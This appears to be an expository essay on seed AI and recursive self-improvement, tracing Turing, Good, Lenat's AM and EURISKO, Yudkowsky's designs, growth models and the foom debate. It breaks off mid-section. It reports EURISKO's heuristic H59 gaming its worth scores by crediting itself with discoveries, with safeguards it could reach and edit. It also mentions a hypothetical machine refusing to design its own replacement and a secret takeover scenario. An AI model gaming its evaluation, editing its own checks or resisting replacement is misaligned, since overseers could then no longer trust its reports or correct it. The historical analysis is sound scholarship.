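# Seed AI and the gap between narrow machine learning and general intelligence

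## What a child machine and a seed AI are

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that would start with modest abilities and reach general intelligence by improving its own design, including the parts that do the improving. General intelligence here means the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The idea descends from a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead of trying to write an adult mind.

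Programmers can write a program for a task they understand well. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples or rewards instead of following written rules, lets computers do many tasks that nobody understands well enough to program. Most of these systems are still narrow, meaning they are competent only at the kind of task they were built or trained for. A program that identifies faces does not also learn chess. Child machines and seed AIs are two proposed ways to get from narrow systems to general intelligence. A child machine would get there by being taught, and a seed AI by rebuilding itself.

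### Turing's child machine

In the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation, Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to play the game well would need at most about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty programmers working at that rate for fifty years would produce roughly the required amount (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion), if none of their work had to be thrown away. Turing thought a faster method was desirable, which led him to propose the child machine.

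To reduce the programming work, Turing considered how an adult mind develops from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Programmers might need to write only the newborn mind and could leave the rest to teaching. How much work this saves depends on how much a newborn brain contains, and Turing's view that it contains little rested more on hope than on evidence. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

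Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so he proposed that an experimenter build one, teach it, see how well it learns, then change the design and try again. He compared the design to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a way to fix it.

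Turing proposed, among other methods, teaching the machine by reward and punishment. The machine should become less likely to repeat what it did shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. This is roughly what engineers now call reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. Turing also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish can convey no more information than the number of signals given. His example was a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem British schoolchildren used to recite, by guessing and being hit for each wrong guess. The child would end up very sore. The machine therefore also needs an "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher can tell it things.

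Turing tried to educate a machine that began with an incomplete program, as Proudfoot describes in *Child machines*. A "pain" signal cancelled a tentative line of the program, and a "pleasure" signal made the line permanent. No suitable computer was available, so a person carried out the machine's rules with pencil, paper and rubber. Turing was disappointed because the machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He thought he could probably train it to become a universal machine, one that can run any program, but not easily without first giving it a systematic external memory. Adding that memory would have built in some of the organisation that the teaching was supposed to supply. A single trial by hand is weak evidence against the idea, and Turing partly blamed the result on a teaching method that was too unlike the way a real child is taught.

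### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good discussed the child machine with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers building first a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. "We could then educate it and teach it its own construction", he wrote, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good's proposal follows Turing's plan up to the education, then adds teaching the machine its own design.

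Three years later he turned the thought into an argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from reinforcement, much as a child does. What would follow from building it can be set out in steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
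2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor's successor.
5. If each machine does what it is able to do, a series of ever better machines follows, and human intelligence is left far behind.

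Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers added the second half of step 3 and the condition in step 5, which Good had left implicit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also pointed out that the argument depends on the assumption that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, which a critic might deny.

Step 1 defines the machine as better than everyone at everything, which includes designing machines, so most of the difficulty is in building such a machine in the first place. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he gave no calculation. (In 1962 he had guessed that all this would happen around 1978.) Step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because a series of improvements can continue forever and still add up to little.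 If the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total never reaches 22 per cent. An explosion needs sustained gains, an assumption that Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects as scientifically implausible.

Good also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead. This proposal, made almost in passing, is closer to a seed AI than his main argument, in which each machine builds another one.

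### Filling an architecture and changing it

According to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "seed AI". He meant an AI that would be the starting point for recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next.

Turing's child machine and a seed AI both start small and improve, but Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes them by whether they change their architecture, meaning a system's parts, how they connect, and the rule by which it learns. A child machine fills a mostly fixed architecture with content, as a student does when she learns French. A seed AI changes the architecture itself, as if the student could rebuild her own memory to make every later language easier to learn.

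Turing's own text falls mostly, but not entirely, on the child machine's side of this line. He considered the objection that a learning machine is a paradox, because a machine's rules of operation should already cover everything it will ever do and so cannot change. He replied that the basic rules stay fixed and learning alters only rules of a "less pretentious kind", and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The Constitution also contains a procedure for amending itself, which makes it somewhat more like a seed AI, but Turing did not discuss this. Yet some of the lesser rules govern the reasoning itself, such as a rule against using a slow method once a quicker one is known, and he thought the machine might work out some of these for itself. Proudfoot quotes his hope for a "snowball effect", with the machine "learning to learn more efficiently". So a child machine can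 get better at learning while its architecture stays the same, and telling it apart from a seed AI requires asking which of its methods a system improves and how deep the changes go, not just whether it improves them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) offers a finer scale in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. It begins with programs that modify themselves without getting better at anything, such as a virus that rewrites its code to escape detection. Other programs tune their own settings against some measure of success. These improve, but the underlying algorithm usually stays the same, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement would allow a system to replace its original algorithm with a fundamentally different one, and to do so more than once. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. He also separated direct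 improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect improvement, in which it works with people or other systems. He argued that scientists who use better and better software to write better AI are at most a limited case of indirect improvement, because the scientists themselves do not improve.

### How developers make a language model

The best-known AI systems today are language models, and the way they are made partly fits Turing's comparison to a notebook. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the architecture and the learning rule. The weights, which start out more or less random, correspond to the notebook's blank sheets.

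Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text, nearly all of it written by people, and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, the penalty is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 for a probability of one half and about 10 for one in a thousand. Good's 1965 paper mentions the same quantity as a measure of the information in a proposition. The training procedure nudges every weight in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. Weights that capture something of how proofs or recipes work help the network predict the next line of one, and so incur lower penalties.

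After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as a set of tests for a computer program) scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Turing's complaint about reward applies here too, since one score for a long attempt gives very little information. It therefore makes sense to do reinforcement learning after pretraining, when the model already produces some attempts worth rewarding and the reward only has to select among them.

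After training, people put the model to use, and its weights mostly stop changing. What a user types can shape the answers for as long as it remains in the text the model is working from. The harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, may also save notes to a file and feed them back in later. These notes can serve as a kind of memory, but they don't change the network that processes them. Continual learning means learning that happens during use and lasts without erasing what came earlier. Developers usually give a language model lasting new abilities by training it further or training another one instead. In Bostrom's terms, such a model looks much more like a child machine than a seed AI, though an unusual child machine, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text and its training mostly ends before it is put to use.

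### Narrow and general

Narrowness and generality are matters of degree, and the ability to learn does not by itself make a system general. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program, for an early Cambridge computer, that played the part of a small child sent out shopping. He called it a child machine, though it could only shop. According to Proudfoot, it learned which shops in its simulated world stocked which goods, so on later errands it could go straight to the right one.

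Great skill at one task does not show that a program could learn others, either. Good pointed out that a chess program might beat a grandmaster because the grandmaster fell into a trap that happened to be in its store of openings, and he wrote that this "would be a hollow victory". He recommended shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes memorised openings nearly useless. A program that relied on those openings would then play much worse, while one that could work out good moves from the position in front of it would keep most of its strength. But even a program that passed this test would have shown only that it can play chess from unfamiliar positions, not that it could learn bridge or follow a recipe.

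It is safer to infer general ability from a single skill in people than in machines, because anyone who plays chess well also has an ordinary human mind that can learn to do other things, while a machine that plays chess well may not be able to. According to the notes on Bostrom's opening chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, board games, which people find intellectually demanding, turned out to be easy for computers, while identifying objects, which people do without effort, turned out to be hard. Such large differences in ability within one system are called jaggedness. They also make it hard to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine with general intelligence at the human level. It is unclear, according to the same notes, which people and which tasks set that level, and whether the machine must also match a person on price. A machine at least as good as a person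 at every mental skill would in practice be far better at many of them.

### Five questions to ask of any attempt

Calling a system a step towards a child machine or a seed AI can mean several things, and a system may do well in one sense but badly in another. Five questions distinguish these meanings.

1. How much did the designers build in? Turing himself was unsure what to recommend. He considered making the child machine as simple as possible, and he also considered giving it a complete system of logical inference from the start. The more the designers supply, the more of the eventual competence is theirs.

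2. How much human-made data did the system need? Turing budgeted for a human child's education. Sample efficiency, the competence that a learner gains from a given amount of experience, shows how near a system comes to that budget.

3. Does it keep learning in use? A system that stops when its training stops can only bring to a new task what it already has, plus whatever the task itself supplies.

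4. How wide did its competence become? Evidence on this has to come from tasks that differ from the training, for the reason that Good's shuffled chess pieces illustrate.

5. Did it improve its own means of learning, and did people take part? More hardware is not enough. In Yampolskiy's example, a system that buys extra memory has merely grown, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify. Nor is one successful round enough. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs run faster and that someone then applies to its own code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, and after a few more passes it would gain nothing at all.

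## EURISKO: a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had met similar diminishing returns in programs that made discoveries more than three decades before Yampolskiy wrote. The first, AM (1976), looked for new mathematical concepts using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work. It started well but then stalled. Lenat wrote its successor, EURISKO, so that the heuristics could also operate on one another. Yudkowsky later cited EURISKO as a precedent for seed AI.

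### AM and the discovery of numbers

AM stored each concept as a frame, a data structure with labelled slots. In *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the journalist George Johnson compared such a concept to a box of slots, some of which point to other boxes. The frame for set union had slots for its definition, examples, more general concepts, and its worth, a score between 0 and 1,000. Lenat started the program with about a hundred very incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, and also wrote 243 heuristics (*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, 1977).

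AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as finding examples of some concept, and rated each task by the reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the highest-rated task, collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to any more general concept, and ran them. The heuristics could fill a blank slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. In an hour AM arrived at hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and at theorems such as unique factorisation (there is only one way to break a whole number into primes).

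In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, who had partly rebuilt Lenat's programs at MIT, traced how AM arrived at the concept of prime numbers. When some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic made the overlap a new concept. Some factorisations are pairs, so AM defined the set of those factorisations, examined the corresponding numbers, and got the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting special case. AM used it to restrict addition to primes, found that the results were the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, an eighteenth-century claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

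AM needed numbers before it could do any of this, and that step looks less impressive when examined in detail. Lenat had given it a test for whether two lists are equal, which AM loosened into a test for whether they are the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE takes two such tests, a general one *p*₁ and a stricter one *p*₂, and looks for a function *f* such that *p*₁(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *p*₂(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true. The function it produced replaced every item in a list with the same token, T. Any two lists of three items then become (T, T, T) and so are equal. Lists of Ts work like tally marks, but Lenat, not AM, named them "Numbers".

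CANONIZE did this only once. According to Haase, it could recognise only a few predefined kinds of grouping, and the lists of Ts had no structure left for it to work on. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), also attached little significance to the arithmetic. AM had started with multisets (collections in which an item can appear more than once), which are the natural way to represent what arithmetic operates on.

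### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat first thought AM ran down because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, such as number theory. He tried storing heuristics as concepts too, so that the program could explore and modify them with the same machinery, but the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part. Many of these parts were more than a page of Lisp code, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it.

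Over about six years, Lenat replaced those two large slots with many small ones. One held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another a slower and more reliable test, and others held the conjectures to propose or the concepts to define. The code in a slot shrank from an average of 60 lines to 3. Changing one slot now had a fair chance of producing a different but sensible heuristic. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot, and about one new kind appeared for every seven heuristics it found.

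Lenat gave the example of a heuristic called H12, which had often been useful. Under another heuristic, anything with a good record was to be generalised, so EURISKO added generalising H12 to its agenda. A third heuristic then made a copy, H12′, replacing the AND that joined the conditions in H12's quick test with OR. H12′ passed the quick test much more often because only one condition had to be true, but it passed the slower test no more often than H12 had, so it mostly wasted time.

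EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an IF slot, another was never to generalise the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most were too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The first heuristic and a variant of the second survived.

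These records fed into the worth scores, and one heuristic exploited them. H59 rose quickly to a worth of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see what it did that was so valuable. It turned out that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and would have had access to any safeguard as well. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. (Another heuristic recommended eliminating all machine-made heuristics. It was among the first that EURISKO eliminated.)

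Both the protected code and its own lack of programming skill kept EURISKO from rewriting everything about itself. Lenat had stored the main control loop as concepts so that the program could improve it, but he reported that changing it "has always resulted in bugs". EURISKO did change some of its other code. Lisp has two tests of equality, a fast strict one and a slower general one, and EURISKO tried swapping one for the other throughout its own functions. Most swaps to the fast test caused errors and most of the others were useless, though a few helped.

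EURISKO had more success with its heuristics. In one run of about 500 hours, starting from some 200 mathematical concepts, it considered a thousand new ones, and Lenat agreed with its judgement that 200 of them were interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful kinds of slot, but the run produced no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. The best evidence that such heuristics helped comes from a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutation produced almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics that EURISKO had induced produced rapid progress. The heuristics thus improved the process of improvement, but Lenat did not measure whether each new heuristic made the next one easier to find, as recursive self-improvement would require.

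### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known result came in the national tournaments of a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the designs decide most battles. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ designs, too many to try one by one. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be best.

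The program mutated the fleet, simulated a battle between versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote several general rules that would each have favoured the winning design, and tested them against past battles or new ones. The surviving rules guided the next mutations. One of the broadest was to choose a nearly extreme value. The 1981 fleet therefore had 96 of the permitted 100 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, which left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. Some of the fleet's features, such as a tiny lifeboat that no enemy weapon could hit, came from accidents in the simulations.

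Lenat won the 1981 tournament with this fleet, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of its advantages, but he won again in 1982 with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to LessWrong, the organisers told him they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed not to. Other players had jeered at both fleets, so the designs were plainly new to them. But the designs exploited loopholes in the rules and had little bearing on real naval warfare. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

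The program used about 1,300 hours of computer time on this. Roughly every 12 hours, Lenat went through its output, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he spotted the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time. The split is his estimate, and he did not test it by running the program without his corrections.

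People also played a large part in the circuit work. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported three experiments in inventing three-dimensional microelectronic devices, which produced some novel designs and design rules. EURISKO generated a device, worked out what the device did, tried to match that to a known function, and evaluated the result. At first it combined regions of semiconductor and electric fields, and soon reproduced the silicon diode and a standard transistor. Lenat explained that these were short sentences in the language he and his colleagues had defined.

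James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, thought this level of description was too low, and the group moved to paths of conduction. The understanding was that Gibbons could find a way to build whatever looked interesting. Heuristics about symmetry then led to a device that computes NAND and OR at the same time, using seven small regions of material. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

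### Why the programs appeared to work

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and the Xerox computer scientist John Seely Brown, attributed these successes mainly to representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. In an example Lenat had used the year before, AM defined a set of sets in a line or two of Lisp, which checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was one too. Replacing "set" with "list" defines a list of lists, another sensible concept. AM was searching among short Lisp programs, and because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, a small change to a short definition often gave a useful mathematical concept. As AM built on its own discoveries, though, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same small changes mostly stopped producing useful concepts.

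This makes AM's success look partly like luck, as Lenat conceded, and suggests that much of the credit belongs to the language rather than the search. That language already existed for mathematics, but Lenat had to develop one for heuristics, with some help from EURISKO, before the search produced much. He also admitted a circularity, because he used his criteria for a suitable subject to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from.

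Some critics doubted that anyone could tell how AM worked. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as a case study of large, impressive programs whose unclear theoretical content gives later researchers little to build on. Lenat agreed with the moral but wished they had picked somebody else's program. He admitted some sloppiness in his thesis. The code contained about 150 rules, some very big because he had sometimes combined several heuristics into one. But he maintained that he had described the control structure accurately and that the complexity lay in the rules. Daniel Bobrow (1981) had already complained in a letter to Lenat, *Your Paper on Heuristics*, that the paper contained "so much advertising" that it obscured the results.

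Haase praised Lenat for going back to examine his own program's failure, which Haase thought was unusual. But Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat's explanation is plausible and fits the way the definitions grew. To test it, someone would have had to change the representation or remove some heuristics while keeping everything else the same.

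### From EURISKO to Cyc

Haase offered a more general account of why discovery programs stall. Suppose a program starts with *n* concepts and can combine at most *k* at a time. The number of new concepts from one round grows roughly as *n*ᵏ, which may be large but is limited. To go further, the program has to combine its new concepts in the next round. CANONIZE failed at this step because it could do nothing with the lists of Ts it had made. EURISKO's small slots kept the cycle going for longer, but they did not supply knowledge of a new subject, which someone had to enter by hand, as Lenat had done with his 146 concepts for Traveller.

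According to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, Lenat concluded that a program cannot drive this kind of search by itself without common sense and a critical mass of knowledge. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. LessWrong describes the result as a database of millions of common-sense concepts and facts with an engine that draws inferences from them. Cyc was originally meant to supply what EURISKO lacked, according to the pseudonymous programmer White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Lenat had tried to build a program that would find things out for itself, and this led him back to entering knowledge by hand, which Turing had proposed the child machine to avoid. Later programs that use language models to edit code get much of their background knowledge from pretraining instead.

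For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check EURISKO's code, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame found the source code of AM and EURISKO in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files. A password had protected the files while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived form of the Lisp system Lenat used. According to White_Flame, the original code needed almost no changes.

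Neither programmer reports repeating the fleet or circuit results, and the copy Lenat used at Xerox, with everything it had accumulated, is probably lost. But people can now run EURISKO without pruning its heuristics each morning, and the results would be better evidence about the 60/40 split than Lenat's own estimate.

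## Yudkowsky's seed AI and the dispute over whether it could work

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its self-modifying heuristics as a tool. He put self-modification at the centre of an early mailing-list definition of a seed AI, and expected the program to keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2000) then announced a long guide to building such a program, and *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. By February 2002 his emphasis had moved to general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2002) guessed in a mailing-list reply that it would take 80 per cent of the effort, with 10 per cent going into making the AI self-improving and 10 per cent into making it "Friendly", his term for an AI with benevolent goals.

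### Five levels of a mind

Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of the design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He blamed earlier failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He thought a mind needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, and he arranged them in five levels, each built on the one below.

| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from |
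|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data structures (in a person, neurons) | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Systems such as vision, which extract features from raw input | Programmers write them |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns such as "red" or "light bulb" | The system abstracts them from experience |
| Thoughts | Structures of concepts, like sentences, made for one occasion | The system composes them as it goes |
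| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | The system carries it out, using the other four levels |

To show the levels working together, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. The concept "triangular" acts on a mental image of a bulb. A flat triangle does not fit a solid object, so the image becomes a pyramid. A glass pyramid would have sharp edges, so the edges become smooth. He estimated that this takes less than a second, and offered the example as an illustration, not as evidence. A program that stores "light bulb" as a bare symbol linked to other symbols has no image to work on.

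Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to write the upper levels directly and leave out the lower ones. He compared this to a team that knew nothing about bits and tried to make a computer add 32-bit numbers by storing every fact of the form "21 + 16 = 37". The team would need eighteen billion billion entries, whereas a computer normally adds two such numbers by applying a few rules to their bits. He admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason.

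According to Yudkowsky, the next worst mistake was to program in concepts that a system should learn for itself. Evolution gave people circuits for edges and shading, but people learn about butterflies by seeing them. He argued that a hand-written concept of a butterfly would be inferior to a learned one. The system might be unable to modify it, much as EURISKO could do little with page-long heuristics. The system would also lack the related concepts it would have picked up while learning about butterflies. Programmers could supply some concepts to get the system started, but the system should replace them with its own as early as possible.

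*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set modest first goals. The parts would work in isolation, and then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, for which the programmers would have set up all the machinery in advance. Yudkowsky listed what a stored concept would have to do: recognise its instances, alter mental images, combine with other concepts, and be easy enough to learn from experience. But the design lacked its most important piece, a data structure that could do all of this at once. He called his account descriptive rather than constructive, and planned to build the system when his institute found the money.

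### Taking over from the programmers

Yudkowsky did not expect self-improvement to produce intelligence from an unintelligent start. A weak AI understands only small parts of any complicated system, including itself, so at first it would improve small components against simple measures supplied by the programmers. He described four stages. In the first, the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs without changing what they compute. In the second, it improves a handful of its own components but doesn't noticeably speed up the project. In the third, it does a significant share of the work, but nearly all progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. EURISKO probably belongs in the second stage, since it wrote some useful heuristics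 but introduced bugs whenever it changed its control loop.

Past the fourth stage, Yudkowsky expected an AI to have several advantages over people. He compared human programmers, who have no sense organ for code, to painters without a visual cortex. An AI could have such a sense, and might then program better than people while it was still less intelligent overall. It could also inspect and adjust how it forms memories or directs attention, which people cannot do. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of steps in that time. An AI could also add hardware. By the figures he used, the prefrontal part of the human brain grew sixfold relative to that of other primates over about five million years, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

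Yudkowsky warned that the strengths of ordinary programs might not carry over to a mind, because the workings of a mind lie several levels above its code. Access to its own code helps an AI only if it can trace how a change in that code affects its thinking.

Yudkowsky also distinguished a seed AI's growth from that of human culture. Culture accelerated as human brains, which stayed roughly constant, worked on a growing stock of knowledge. A seed AI would also get better at making improvements. He knew of no process in nature that worked this way, and concluded that the history of culture could not show how fast a seed AI would improve, whether early or late. He thought the key question was whether one improvement would lead to only one or two more or set off a long chain.

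### How far one improvement leads

A simple model puts numbers on the dominoes. Call the first improvement one unit, and suppose each unit leads to *k* further units. The total is

*T* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, subtracting *k* times the series from the series itself leaves *T* − *kT* = 1, so *T* = 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| *k* | Total after 10 further rounds | Total after 50 further rounds | Final total |
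|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

When *k* is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the final total from 10 to 100, so even a good rough estimate of *k* might not show which kind of growth to expect. For Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code, gains of 20 and then 3 per cent make *k* about 0.15. Even if that ratio held forever, all the passes after the first would together add less than 4 percentage points.

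A *k* below 1 can still be important while people take part. If human researchers contribute one unit of improvement a year through their own work and *k* is 0.9, each unit eventually becomes ten, so the AI multiplies human progress tenfold. But when people stop contributing, progress soon fades.

The model has two weaknesses. First, *k* need not stay constant. If it starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.1 each round, the total comes to only about 6. Second, the model leaves out time. At *k* = 1.1, each round brings 10 per cent more improvement than the one before. That is an explosion if a round takes a day, but if a round takes five years, the gains grow by about 2 per cent a year, an ordinary rate of economic growth.

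Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds time to the analysis by expressing the rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same amount every year, which corresponds to a *k* of exactly 1. If recalcitrance rises faster, progress slows. So *k* stays at 1 or above as long as each gain raises the available effort by at least the same percentage as the difficulty.

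Improvement might also get easier over time. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, a system that starts at level 1 and initially improves at a rate of one level a year reaches level 2 after six months and level 10 after about eleven, and the formula gives infinity at one year. This is hyperbolic growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that frictions in real, finite systems usually slow such growth long before then, so that it follows an S-shaped curve.

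In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what evidence there was about the returns a system gets from reinvesting its intelligence. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky distinguished three increasingly steep paths, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", and considered the possibility that returns are only logarithmic. With base-2 logarithms, investing 1,000 units would yield about 10, reinvesting the 10 would yield about 3.3, and reinvesting the 3.3 would yield about 1.7. Yudkowsky expected better returns, partly because natural selection, without becoming any cleverer, had produced human brains from ape-like ones in a few million years and had shown no clear sign of slowing down. But that is evidence about how hard it is for evolution to improve brains, and it may be harder or easier for an AI to improve programs.

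### Whether one project could contain the loop

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a blog debate from late 2008 about whether one AI could improve itself quickly enough to leave everyone else behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results secret until it could take over most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable.

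Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this kind of self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it exceptionally productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much, since useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

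Hanson thought one competitor's lead over the rest tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if rivals can copy one another or need one another's products. He also thought information had leaked more easily in the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions, so the gains had spread more widely.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added others, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of early wins explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, whereas a seed AI would improve the part that does the thinking. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build on early wins any more than human teams with tools do.

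Engelbart's project is only one case, and its trouble came at least partly from running out of money. It makes Hanson's point about small insights plausible, but it doesn't show where the insights have to come from. If an AI could run as thousands of copies that build, use and criticise its tools, a single project might contain something like the community he had in mind. The project would still need computers, experiments and knowledge from outside.

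Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that the loop needed a single self-improving program. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treated AI research as a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, writing the code, running the tests and comparing the results. Specialised services could automate these tasks one by one, and better services would speed up the development of later ones. General ability would belong to the services as a whole, including those that create new services, and no service would have to understand or rewrite itself.

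Yudkowsky had already rejected something similar in 2002, arguing that no set of separate subsystems, one for each kind of problem, could match the breadth of a mind that deliberates. He also suspected that specialised programs would fall short of people even in most single areas. This is a serious objection to a fixed set of services, but a weaker one to Drexler's proposal, in which the collection keeps adding services as new tasks come up. Drexler's argument shows that fast improvement would not require a seed AI. It does not show that improvement would be slow, because *k* in the model of growth can describe a thousand services as well as one program.

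### Whether self-improvement has to run out

After decades of programs that learned for a while and then stalled, many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit. They called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out three arguments for the researchers' view but rejects it.

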